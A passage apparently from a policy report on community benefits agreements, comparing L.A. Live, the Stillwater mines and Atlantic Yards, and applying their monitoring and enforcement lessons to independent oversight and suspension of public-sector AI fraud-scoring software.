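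The report listed 3,430 living wage jobs out of 4,667, or 73%. But it included 613 jobs at the Staples Center, which the agreement excluded from the calculation. AEG said it counted them because those employees also worked elsewhere in the district. Without them, the share falls to 69.6%, just short of the goal.

The average also hid large differences between employers. Only 237 of the 1,213 restaurant and catering jobs, about 20%, counted as living wage jobs, while all 1,089 hotel jobs did. Under the agreement, any job with a union contract counted, whatever it paid. Jobs at a law firm and a sports broadcaster also raised the average, but those employers would have had to pay well anyway to attract staff.

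Missing the goal had few consequences. AEG had to meet the coalition to agree on further steps if the share fell below 56% for two years in a row and AEG had also neglected duties such as reporting and consultation. Without yearly reports, nobody could tell whether the share had ever fallen that low.

The non-profit that ran the training and referral programme was responsible for the hiring reports. It had not signed the agreement, so it is unclear whether anyone was legally bound to produce them. Marantz asked the non-profit, AEG and the city clerk for the reports but received none. AEG was required to contribute at most $100,000 to the hiring programme, and Marantz suggests that the administrative burden on the coalition may help explain the missing reports.

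### How a fifth of the homes came to cost $40,000 each

The housing promise looked much firmer. AEG and any later developers had to "develop or cause to be developed" one affordable home for every five homes in the district, but the agreement did not define that phrase. At first the city's own contract with AEG made up for this, because under it the city would not issue permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until at least 40 affordable ones existed.

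AEG later sold some of the land and asked the city to clarify what everyone owed. In 2005 the city revised its contract so that developers could meet the requirement by contributing $40,000 per affordable home, with no adjustment for inflation. Coalition members objected that this would not pay for a home, but the vague wording of their agreement gave them little basis to sue.

Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million to five projects with 366 homes, roughly a tenth of what the homes cost. That implies an average cost of about $360,000 per home, nine times the cap. Public programmes and banks paid most of the rest. Of the 377 affordable homes in the projects that earned the developers credit, 200 were dormitory units for people aged 16 to 24 in a job training scheme, although the agreement gave priority to homes suitable for families. The coalition's lawyer protested,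 but the coalition then dropped the matter in exchange for contributions to a community land trust, a non-profit that holds land for affordable housing. AEG and the other developer's parent company each gave the trust $200,000.

### The building a block away

To estimate what would have happened without the agreement, Marantz looked at Metropolitan Lofts, a 264-home building one block from the district. It had no CBA, but it received federal tax credits for low-income housing, and the city's redevelopment agency required 20% of its homes to go to tenants with no more than half the area's median income. The L.A. Live agreement also required 20%, but only 6% had to go to tenants that poor, and some could go to households with up to 80% of the median.

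The homes credited to L.A. Live reached poorer tenants than the agreement required. But all of them except the dormitory also used the federal tax credits, whose rules were stricter than the agreement's and probably explain the result. The agreement may have had more effect on the size of the homes. The L.A. Live projects had 84 apartments with three or four bedrooms, while Metropolitan Lofts had none.

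One building shows that a fifth of a project's homes could be affordable without a coalition, but it cannot show what AEG would have done without one. The redevelopment agency also had a general policy of making 15% of homes affordable. Applied to the 380 homes finished in the district by mid-2013, that policy would have produced 57 affordable homes, compared with 76 under the agreement. By this measure, the agreement would have added 19 affordable homes.

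The $1 million for parks may have added nothing to total spending. Developers normally pay the city fees for parks, and the coalition had promised to support AEG's request to deduct its contribution from those fees. Some members did not mind, because the city had been slow to spend such fees and, as one of the coalition's lawyers told Marantz, they wanted money the coalition could control. By that standard they succeeded, since the money went to two projects in neglected neighbourhoods nearby.

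### A more favourable evaluation

Saito and Truong (2014) were much more positive in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement*, concluding that AEG "has met the CBA goals" and praising its work with community groups. They conducted 23 interviews, and one of the two researchers attended the coalition's monthly steering meetings for more than three years.

They provide most of what is known about hiring. At AEG's first job fair, about 3,000 people applied for some 300 jobs, and very few of the coalition's roughly 200 applicants got one. AEG then reserved hours for the coalition's applicants and accepted its customer service training in place of a year's experience. The coalition placed 338 people at the arena and a new theatre by the end of 2007, and more than 120 at a cinema in 2009. AEG had its own reasons to continue. Its human resources director said that nearly 40% of applicants from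 the general public failed background checks, compared with 3% of the coalition's.

Marantz disputes the conclusion about hiring because the agreement defined the goal for the whole project over six-month periods, and Saito and Truong give no such figures. The 338 people the coalition placed would have been 68% of hires if employers had hired 500 people in that period, but 34% if they had hired 1,000. The goal also covered local and low-income people who applied on their own. At the first job fair, AEG turned away most of a coalition organiser's applicants, but she acknowledged that it complied because most of the people it hired came from low-income areas. AEG might therefore have met the goal without the training programme, though the programme did affect which local people got the jobs.

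On housing, the two studies mainly count different things. Saito and Truong credit AEG with $6.4 million in loans and grants towards 181 homes, although its 224 condominiums required only 45. Marantz also counts the other developer and its dormitory, and asks how much of the cost the loans and grants covered.

Their larger disagreement is over what to compare L.A. Live with. Saito and Truong use earlier projects that displaced poor residents and gave them almost nothing. Marantz uses what laws, subsidies and union contracts would have required in the same years. Marantz's comparison better shows what a CBA adds, but it can overstate what the law achieves by itself. When AEG built the Staples Center in the 1990s, it promised living wages verbally, received its subsidies, and then argued that the living wage law did not apply to it. The unions had to negotiate again. For L.A. Live, the coalition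 had a contract it could have used to enforce that law, though Marantz found no sign that it did.

By focusing on money, Marantz also leaves out what the coalition gained as an organisation. Some of its members later negotiated an agreement, which supporters valued at $500 million, over the expansion of the city's airport. In 2012 the land trust bought a 48-unit apartment complex whose tenants had organised against eviction. Even so, one immigrant who had at first welcomed the L.A. Live agreement told Saito and Truong years later that the developer "gave us pebbles".

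### How neighbours inspect two mines in Montana

Residents near two platinum and palladium mines in Montana can collect evidence themselves, whereas the L.A. Live coalition depended on other people's reports. The *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2023 text) between Stillwater Mining Company, Northern Plains Resource Council, Cottonwood Resource Council and Stillwater Protective Association dates from May 2000. Ranchers, farmers and conservationists founded Northern Plains in 1972, and the other two groups are its local affiliates, one near each mine.

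Representatives of the three groups can enter the mines, usually with 24 hours' notice, to take photographs, meet employees and collect water samples. They leave part of each sample with the company, so both sides can test the same water. They can also watch the company's own sampling and take duplicates. Underground visits need the company's consent, which it cannot unreasonably refuse. Lancaster's data centre neighbours, by contrast, depend on the city to order noise checks.

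The company reimburses up to $135,000 a year of the groups' costs, adjusted for inflation, including the fees of scientists they choose. An agent who works for the groups pays the bills from a fund the company supplies. For joint studies, the two sides pick an expert together. If they cannot agree, each nominates three, each can strike out two of the other's names, and a random draw decides among the rest. The Denver Post (2000) reported that the company expected to produce more than a million ounces of metal a year, at $500 to $600 an ounce. The $135,000 limit would be less than 0.03% of the resulting revenue, which would be at least $500 million a year.

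Most of the information is public by default. If the company wants to keep something secret, it must explain in writing why disclosure would harm its competitive position, and the groups can challenge that explanation in court. Groups that leak a genuine secret must pay fines. When data show that the company has broken the agreement, the groups may have to wait 60 days before publishing, but only if the company fixes the violation under a plan that both sides approve. They don't have to wait if the violation is a repeat or breaks environmental law.

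### Trigger levels and tied votes

Each mine has "trigger levels" for nitrogen, metals and other measures in the groundwater and rivers, so that the company has to act on the data. If a reading crosses a trigger level under the conditions in the mine's plan, the company has to respond, and the required response becomes stronger over three tiers. Corrective measures can cost the company up to $500,000 a year.

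The triggers have detected pollution that the modelling behind the mines' permits had not predicted. Zuzulock (2022) reported in *Good Neighbor Agreement Water Resources Adaptive Management Plan Development and Implementation* that nitrogen had exceeded trigger levels in both groundwater and surface water. The two sides spent three years developing a new plan to monitor and reduce the pollution. Zuzulock is an engineer who advises the residents' groups, but the company accepted the same account of high nitrogen levels when it signed the amended agreement.

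An oversight committee for each mine makes the joint decisions. The company and the groups have two votes each, so each side needs at least one vote from the other to win. Paul Hawks, a rancher who helped to negotiate the agreement, told Public News Service (2020) that this kept both sides talking. If a committee remains deadlocked for 120 days, either side can demand arbitration, and the whole process should take no more than about 11 months. The award binds the company only up to a limit, such as $1 million a year for new technology. Above that, the groups are entitled to present to the company's board. They can go straight to court if the company breaks a fixed duty, such as letting them in.

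The agreement does not give residents control over daily operations. If they sue over a mine's permit, the company can suspend the related parts of the agreement and end those parts after 18 months if the case is still open. But residents can testify against a permit without losing anything. The clauses that silenced the PKKP at Juukan Gorge did not allow this.

### Why Stillwater lasted

The company needed something from its neighbours because it wanted to expand one mine and open another, and the groups had already sued over the expansion. According to Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement* (2025), the groups invited the company to talk and got a reply within two weeks. They then hired an expert to train them in negotiation and bargained for about a year. They also had reason to settle, because state legislators had weakened the law behind an earlier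 lawsuit while that suit was pending.

Other conditions are harder to copy. The groups existed long before the negotiations and still exist, unlike most of the signatories at Atlantic Yards. The mines cannot move and keep needing new permits, so the company has a continuing reason to stay on good terms. The rivers also provide evidence outside the company's control. Even so, Northern Plains Resource Council's *Good Neighbor Agreement* page describes the arrangement as dependent on local volunteers, who have to keep turning up for decades. The contract lasts until mining ends, the company restores the land, and the water leaving the site returns to its original quality.

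The parties have amended the agreement seven times, most recently in October 2023, and it has stayed in force under four owners of the mines. They extended it to groundwater after nitrogen levels rose. In KTVQ's *Sibanye Stillwater celebrates 25th anniversary of Good Neighbor Agreement with environmental groups* (2025), a company executive called the agreement the cornerstone of the Montana operations, though both sides remembered a rough first five years. Separately, Mining Weekly's *Sibanye-Stillwater receives strike notice for sections of its US PGM operations* (2026) reported that the owner received a strike notice from the United Steelworkers in September 2026 covering one mine and its metal processing plant.

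Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement* describes some continuing problems. The cost of outside engineers has grown sharply, the two sides disagree about how much money the company must set aside for closing the mines, and some local people think the agreement holds back the economy. Such a close relationship also carries a risk of capture. Northern Plains Resource Council published an announcement titled *Members applaud safe and thorough plan to keep East Boulder Mine operating*. The applause could mean that residents had improved the plan, or that 20 years of cooperation had made them less critical. Outsiders can more easily judge which is true because the residents have the right to choose their own scientists and publish the data.

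Stillwater is much better evidence that agreements help detect problems than that they improve results. According to the agreement's text, the company removes more than 90% of pollutants before discharging water, far more than the law requires, but it had also won environmental awards before it signed. Some of this might therefore have happened without the agreement. The nitrogen response is the strongest sign that the agreement made a difference, because the neighbours' triggers required action on a problem that the permits had not provided for.

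### What an AI monitor would need

Take the benefits office and its fraud software from the earlier example. An independent monitor working for claimants would need close equivalents of the rights at Stillwater:

| At the mines | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Shared database of water readings | Logs of every score, flag, caseworker decision and later reversal |
| Advance notice of permit changes | Version history showing each change to the model, cut-off score, data or purpose |
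| Site visits and duplicate samples | Test access to the software in use |
| Right to raise local concerns | Complaint and appeal data, by software version and group of claimants |
| Up to $135,000 a year and a choice of experts | A fixed budget that the office cannot cut after a bad report |
| Public data unless the company justifies secrecy | Right to publish findings without the office's approval |

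Logs and version history are most useful together. Suppose successful appeals double in June. The monitor can see from the logs that flags rose from 500 a month to 900, and from the version history that the office lowered the cut-off score on 28 May. Without the history, the office could blame a change in the people applying. The logs also need to cover claims that the software did not flag, or the monitor cannot calculate how often the software flags honest people.

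The benefits office controls its evidence much more completely than a mine does, because residents can test river water downstream of a mine, but claimants cannot observe the software from outside. The office should therefore send the monitor a copy of the logs every day, so that nobody can quietly edit them later. The monitor could also submit invented claims that the office cannot distinguish from real ones. If two claims that differ only in the applicant's nationality get different scores, the monitor has found a problem without relying on the office's records. The monitor would need to tell the office afterwards which claims were invented, so that the office does not pay them.

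Complaints can help the monitor decide where to look, but they can't establish how common an error is. Many claimants will not know that software flagged them, and some will be too afraid of losing their benefits to object. Ten complaints from 10,000 claimants could mean that the system works well or that hardly anyone understands it. A sudden rise in complaints from one group could still trigger an investigation. If the contract caps wrongful flags at 5%, the first trigger should be lower, perhaps 4%, so that the office has to investigate before it breaks the cap.

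The monitor's budget has to match the work. The two-stage audit described earlier would take about 4,000 hours, or $200,000 at $50 an hour. A monitor with $20,000 could check the logs and test the system with invented claims, but would have to save the full audit for when those checks found something suspicious.

The right to publish needs more limits here than it does for river water data, because the logs contain details of people's private lives. Reviewers could examine individual files under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals, leaving out groups so small that readers could identify someone. The office may also have good reason to hide the exact signs of fraud that the software looks for. As at Stillwater, it should have to justify anything it withholds in writing to someone who can overrule it. A 60-day delay before publishing bad results would be too long for a claimant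 who cannot pay the rent, unless the office stopped using the flags in the meantime.

To learn whether the agreement had an effect, the monitor also needs figures from before it took effect and from a similar place without one. Suppose wrongful flags fall from 8% to 5% in the year after signing. In a similar city that uses the same software without an agreement, they fall from 8% to 6% because the vendor released a better model. The monitor can then credit the agreement with about one percentage point of the drop, not three. This comparison is easier for software than it was in Los Angeles, since many offices may run the same version at once. But the other city would have to keep comparable logs and be willing to share the results.

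## Enforcing a broken agreement

Even when residents can show that a company has broken its promise, someone still has to make it comply or pay. In Brooklyn, community groups won a firm deadline for affordable housing, with a large penalty if the developer missed it. The developer missed the deadline, and the state agency that could have collected the penalty chose not to.

### The 2014 settlement at Atlantic Yards

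Most signatories of the 2005 Atlantic Yards community benefits agreement were defunct or inactive within a decade, so a different coalition, BrooklynSpeaks, challenged the delay in building the project's affordable housing. Empire State Development, the state agency in charge of the project, had given the developer until 2035 to finish 2,250 affordable apartments. BrooklynSpeaks prepared a federal fair housing lawsuit over the delay. Residents of four nearby districts were to get preference for half the apartments, but rising rents were pushing Black residents out of those districts, so fewer of them would benefit with each year of delay.

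The coalition threatened to sue at a good moment. Forest City Ratner was about to sell 70% of the remaining project to Greenland, a Chinese state-owned developer, and a lawsuit could have upset the sale. The two sides settled on 27 June 2014, before the groups filed anything. BrooklynSpeaks describes the settlement as a set of linked documents:

1. ESD promised the groups in a letter that it would require all 2,250 apartments by 2025. It then wrote the deadline and the penalties into its own contract with the developer.
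2. Forest City agreed to give $250,000 to a fund for protecting local tenants.
3. The city undertook to spend any penalties on affordable housing in the four districts.
4. The groups gave up the legal claims they had at that date.

ESD also created an advisory corporation to monitor the project, with the governor appointing nine of its 14 directors. Atlantic Yards Report's *Looking at the agreement for affordable housing and public oversight* (2014) pointed out that enforcement stayed with ESD. One of the coalition's two signatories, Michelle de la Uz, later said that the groups had wanted a body with "real powers and teeth" but could not get one, according to Atlantic Yards Report's *Is BrooklynSpeaks getting ready to sue over affordable housing, or renegotiate terms?*

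The penalty was $2,000 a month in liquidated damages for each apartment unfinished after May 2025. By then developers had completed 1,374 apartments and had 876 left to build, so the penalty would total $1,752,000 a month, or about $21 million a year. The remaining apartments were to stand on a platform over a rail yard, but nobody had built the platform. Greenland, which had been in sole charge since Forest City left in 2018, had defaulted on nearly $350 million in loans.

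### Why the state did not collect

ESD at first presented its decision as a postponement. In June 2025 a spokesperson said that the damages "have not been waived" and that the agency kept the right to collect them, as Gothamist's *Brooklyn leaders say NY can't suspend millions in affordable housing penalties* (2025) reported. Greenland and its lenders had until August to transfer the project to a new developer. They missed that deadline too, and ESD again did not collect the penalties, according to Gothamist's *Yet another delay in Atlantic Yards housing plan* (2025).

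Officials gave a fuller explanation that month. Greenland had claimed that "unavoidable delays", which the contract defines to include government action, kept it from finishing, and had threatened to sue if ESD demanded the money. ESD disagreed but feared that a lawsuit would stall the project. Gothamist's *Why did NY waive $5.25M in Atlantic Yards fines?* (2025) also reported officials saying that the penalties would not accrue in the meantime, so ESD's reserved right to collect is worth little.

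The community groups argued that ESD could not suspend the payments alone, because it had promised them in a settlement whose terms it could not change without the groups' agreement. The groups considered suing but had not by August 2025. They would probably have had to sue ESD rather than Greenland, since the damages clause was in a contract they had not signed. Oder (2025) observed in *Does developer Greenland USA have a case for Unavoidable Delay?* that this contract also gives ESD a "Right To Refrain" from using any of its rights at any time. A court would have to decide whether ESD's letter to the groups limited that right.

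There had been warnings. Atlantic Yards Report's *Unavoidable Delay* (2018) had noted that the 2025 deadline had some flexibility. In 2022, ESD declined to collect damages for another missed deadline, the one for a public atrium called the Urban Room.

ESD had reasonable grounds for caution. Greenland could not pay its lenders, and the housing consultant Jordan Barowitz told Gothamist that collecting fines would make an uneconomic project even less likely to go ahead. But the transit authority that owns the rail yard kept collecting what the project owed it for development rights. Oder adds that Greenland needed ESD's permission to move the bulk of an unbuilt tower to another site, which gave ESD leverage it apparently did not use.

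### Twelve million dollars and a new timetable

In October 2025 a joint venture led by Cirrus Real Estate Partners and the developer LCOR took over the rail yard sites through a foreclosure auction. ESD accepted $12 million for affordable housing instead of the penalties, an amount equal to just under seven months of them. The Real Deal's *Pacific Park gets new development team, $12M for affordable housing fund* (2025) calculated that a two-year delay would have cost $42 million under the 2014 terms. BrooklynSpeaks' *In the new Atlantic Yards plan, the public pays more* estimates the full liability at nearly $180 million, which implies an average delay of about eight and a half years per apartment.

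The $12 million comes in stages: $4.5 million at the start, $2.5 million with a memorandum on the new plan, and $5 million when ESD's board approves the plan. ESD could still have claimed the full damages, less any payments, if there had been no memorandum by 31 July 2026. Cirrus signed one on 28 July.

The memorandum is not binding. Oder's *Belatedly Released State Document Suggests Subsidies Would Exceed $700M* sets out its main terms. The project would grow by 2,382 apartments to 8,812, but only 366 of the added apartments would be affordable, so the affordable share would fall from 35% to about 30%. The developers would have until 2037 to finish the towers on the first rail yard block, and until 2040 or 2042 for the second. They could buy a one-year extension for $500,000 and another for $1 million, so two more years would cost about as much as one month did under the 2014 settlement.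 The state would contribute $350 million to the first platform, but the memorandum does not require the developers to post a bond or return subsidies if they fail.

The state's approval process was starting in September 2026, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026), and Oder expects it to take about 18 months. The final contracts could still include stronger penalties. BrooklynSpeaks has accused the state of reneging on the settlement but did not announce a lawsuit in its response to the new plan.

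### The people owed the homes did not control the penalty

The damages clause was well drafted in some respects. It set a number of apartments, a deadline and an amount of damages, and anyone could count the missing apartments. But only ESD could demand payment, and the money would go to a city fund. ESD wanted the project finished, as did the governor it answered to. ESD had nothing to lose by forgiving the debt, and enforcing the clause would have led to a lawsuit.

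Two additions would have changed this. The settlement could have let the groups demand payment themselves if ESD had not done so within 30 days, and required their consent to any extension. The developer could also have deposited a year's damages, about $21 million, with a bank in advance. The housing fund could then have drawn the money in June 2025, and Greenland would have had to sue to get it back. Without the deposit, Greenland could keep the money and threaten to sue anyone who asked for it.

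Groups that control a remedy may still choose to compromise. In 2022, the developer of two nearby projects on Atlantic Avenue pledged to make 35% of the apartments affordable. After interest rates rose, the developer asked for easier terms, and the non-profits backing the pledge agreed to renegotiate, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026). The share fell to 25%, but the developer donated another lot for 46 affordable apartments. Engquist defended the deal in *Bait and switch?* (2026) because the three sites together still reach 35%. Residents could fairly object that the talks were private. Still, the non-profits got land in return for their concession, whereas the Atlantic Yards groups had no part in setting the $12 million price.

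### Comparing the remedies

The times below are rough, since they depend on the contract and the court.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost to residents | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Often years | High, including proof of loss | Anyone with rights under the contract |
| Court order | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one | High, and the court may require a deposit | Anyone with rights under the contract |
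| Money held in advance | About a week | Low | Whoever the contract allows to draw on it |
| Loss of tax benefits | Months, often after a yearly review | Low | Usually only the government |
| Arbitration | Months to more than a year | Moderate, including the arbitrator's fees | Usually only the parties |
| Suspension of the activity | Minutes to days, if the contract allows it directly | Low | Whoever the contract names, or else a court or regulator |

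Ordinary damages work poorly for most community promises because they compensate whoever sues for their own loss, and a coalition promised 100 homes for other people has lost little money itself. Liquidated damages avoid this problem, but courts will not enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. A sum that courts will enforce may be too small to change the company's behaviour. For example, state officials now put the cost of the Atlantic Yards platforms at $700 million. Borrowing that much at 5% would cost $35 million a year, so a developer that expected little profit from the towers might rather pay $21 million a year in damages than build.

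A court order can get people what they were promised. Judges are fairly willing to order a company to stop doing something, such as exceeding a noise limit, but they are reluctant to supervise the construction of a building. Arbitrators may go further. In 1960 New York's highest court narrowly upheld an arbitration award that ordered a developer to build a store, even though the developer said it could not get a mortgage.

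Temporary orders are faster but can be expensive. The person asking for one usually has to deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If stopping work on a data centre costs $2 million a month, a neighbourhood group could not afford the deposit for even a short pause. An agreement can cap the deposit at, say, $1,000. It can also require the company to pay the group's legal fees if the group wins, which American courts do not normally order without a contract term or statute.

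St. Louis's fixed damages remove the need to prove a loss, and Lancaster's letter of credit removes the need to pursue the debtor for payment. An agreement with both would let residents collect quickly, if they or someone accountable to them could demand payment.

Losing a tax abatement can cost a company far more than any of these sums, but the officials who granted it have to act to remove it, and they may be unwilling to admit that the deal has failed. A better clause would end the abatement automatically unless an independent monitor certified each year that the company had kept its promises. Without that certification, the abatement would continue only if officials acted to save it.

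### What courts have decided

In 2010, Vicki Been found no decision directly about enforcing a CBA. The later disputes over L.A. Live, Kingsbridge Armory and Atlantic Yards have added little, because they ended in settlement or concerned something else. Ordinary contract law favors a coalition that signed an agreement containing a clear promise, but the coalition can cite hardly any rulings on similar contracts.

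The best guidance for residents who did not sign comes from cases about other public contracts. American law lets outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them a right, but not if they would merely have benefited. Courts are especially cautious about allowing this when a government signs, because a whole city could otherwise sue. In *Moch* (1928), New York's highest court held that a warehouse owner could not sue a water company for failing to supply the city's fire hydrants, even though the company had promised the city it would.

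Two California cases show how courts may decide whether people who did not sign an agreement can enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ jobless residents of East Los Angeles, and residents sued when the jobs did not appear. The state's supreme court ruled against them by one vote. It reasoned that the programme was meant to help the neighbourhood as a whole, and that the contracts already provided for the companies to repay the government. In *Zigas* (1981), a lower court let tenants sue a landlord who had charged more than its agreement with a federal housing agency allowed. The tenants were a small, definite group, and the landlord had taken the money directly from them.

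By this reasoning, a city resident hoping for a job at a data centre would have a weak claim. A benefit claimant would have a stronger one if an office stopped their payments without the human review it had promised. Neither should rely on a judge's guess about what the parties intended. An explicit right to enforce the promise, like the one in the Kingsbridge wage clause, would largely settle the matter, though many contracts explicitly rule out such a right.

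Public contracts that only repeat a legal duty are even harder for communities to enforce. In *Astra* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that health clinics could not sue drug makers for breaking price agreements with the federal government, because the agreements only restated a law that gave clinics no right to sue. A deployer's promise to a city that it will "comply with anti-discrimination law" could meet the same objection. A promise to keep wrongful flags below a specific cap would be harder to dismiss on that ground.

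### New owners and companies with no other assets

Developers commonly set up a separate company for each project, so that a failed project cannot bring down the rest of the business. Suppose such a company owns a data centre with a $480 million mortgage and owes residents $30 million. The data centre's tenant leaves, the lender forecloses, and the building sells for $450 million, all of which goes to the lender. The residents still have a valid claim against the company, but it now owns nothing, and its wealthy parent isn't liable because it never signed the agreement.

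Foreclosure may also end a promise attached to the land. It generally wipes out claims that came after the mortgage, so the new owner might not have to respect a noise limit signed after it. Bankruptcy law also lets a company abandon many continuing contracts, leaving the other side to claim damages alongside the company's other unsecured creditors.

Several clauses reduce these risks:

- The agreement goes on the public land records before any mortgage, or the lender agrees in writing that it will survive foreclosure.
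- A sale is not valid until the buyer accepts the duties in writing, and the seller remains liable until then.
- The same rule applies to a sale of the company itself, since its owners could otherwise sell its shares and leave the land where it is.
- A parent company guarantees the promises, or a bank holds money that residents can still draw on if the developer goes bankrupt.
- If a community group closes, a named successor takes over its rights.

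The last of these would have helped in Brooklyn when ACORN closed. Only six of the ten data centre agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared mention mortgages and foreclosure.

A duty can lose its value even if it legally passes to a new owner. The Atlantic Yards contract let Forest City transfer its obligations along with its interest in the project, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2014). The penalties survived the sale to Greenland and could have been part of the price of replacing Greenland. Gib Veconi, who signed the settlement with de la Uz, argued that the incoming investors were sophisticated and knew they were taking on this liability. But ESD wanted a company that would finish the project, which gave the investors a chance to negotiate the debt down.

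The new developers' ability to pay is also uncertain. Oder's *Waiting for the MOU* found that a limited liability company called Brooklyn Ascending Owner signed the agreement to pay the $12 million. A Cirrus housing fund reported in March 2026 that it had raised $137.7 million, according to Oder's *How Much Money Does Cirrus Workforce Housing Have*. That is less than BrooklynSpeaks' estimate of the full damages, though Cirrus may have other money. Oder suggests requiring a bond, so that the next penalty does not depend on how much money the developer has left.

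Software vendors change hands too, and a buyer may discontinue the version that a city tested. People affected by the software are safer with a promise from the agency that uses it than with one from the vendor, since an agency such as a benefits office can't dissolve itself to escape a contract. The agency can then require the vendor to make any buyer take on the vendor's duties.

### Stopping an AI system and repairing what it did

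ESD's main argument against enforcement was that it would delay the homes the groups wanted. This argument is much weaker for an AI system that is harming people. Switching off fraud software does not deprive honest claimants of anything they were promised, as long as the office keeps paying them. So although suspension would defeat the purpose of a housing promise, it is the best first remedy for many AI systems. It also requires no estimate of anyone's loss.

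The right to suspend a system should belong to someone outside the office that uses it. In the earlier example of a benefits office, the claimants' monitor could order the office to stop using the software's flags immediately after a failed audit. An arbitrator would review the order within ten working days, and it would lapse if the arbitrator found no breach, so a mistaken order would deprive the office of automated flags for at most two weeks. Politico's journalists, who had no such right, waited 21 months.

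Sometimes switching a system off is dangerous. A hospital may have reorganised its wards around software that warns of infections, and patients could die if the warnings suddenly stopped. Instead of switching the software off, the hospital should have to return to the last version that passed its tests, or have staff check every patient until it can do so.

Suspending a system does not help the people it has already harmed. Dutch tax officials, partly using risk-scoring software, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. In December 2020 the government promised the victims at least €30,000 each, but by then many had spent years in debt, and some had lost their homes. An agreement should therefore require the office using the system to reopen past decisions without waiting for each person to appeal.

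The number of cases to reopen depends on how often the monitor tests the system. If the software flags 900 claims a month and last passed an audit six months ago, the office has 5,400 cases to reopen. A caseworker who reviews 20 a day would need 270 working days, and ten caseworkers would need 27. Audits every two months would cut the number of cases to 1,800. The office should start with claimants whose payments stopped, and restore their payments while it reviews their files.

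Money set aside in advance suits this stage. A claimant who has not received three payments of $1,000 needs the $3,000 immediately, and may also owe a landlord late fees. A fund of $500,000 could advance $1,000 to 500 people while the office worked out what it owed each of them. Ordinary damages would come too late, and few claimants could afford a lawyer for a claim this small.

The office must also deal with the data the software leaves behind. If it sent fraud scores to the police or a housing agency, it should have to tell the recipients which scores were wrong. Regulators have ordered companies to delete such material. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years, after the system wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters. It also made Rite Aid delete the images and any models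 built from them. The customers could not have started that case themselves, but a contract can give affected people the same remedy.

Repair is less realistic for workers whom an AI system replaces. An employer can switch the system off in minutes, but a year after the layoffs many of the workers will have taken other jobs or moved away. A right to have an arbitrator decide the dispute before the employer introduces the system would protect workers better than any remedy that begins after they have left.
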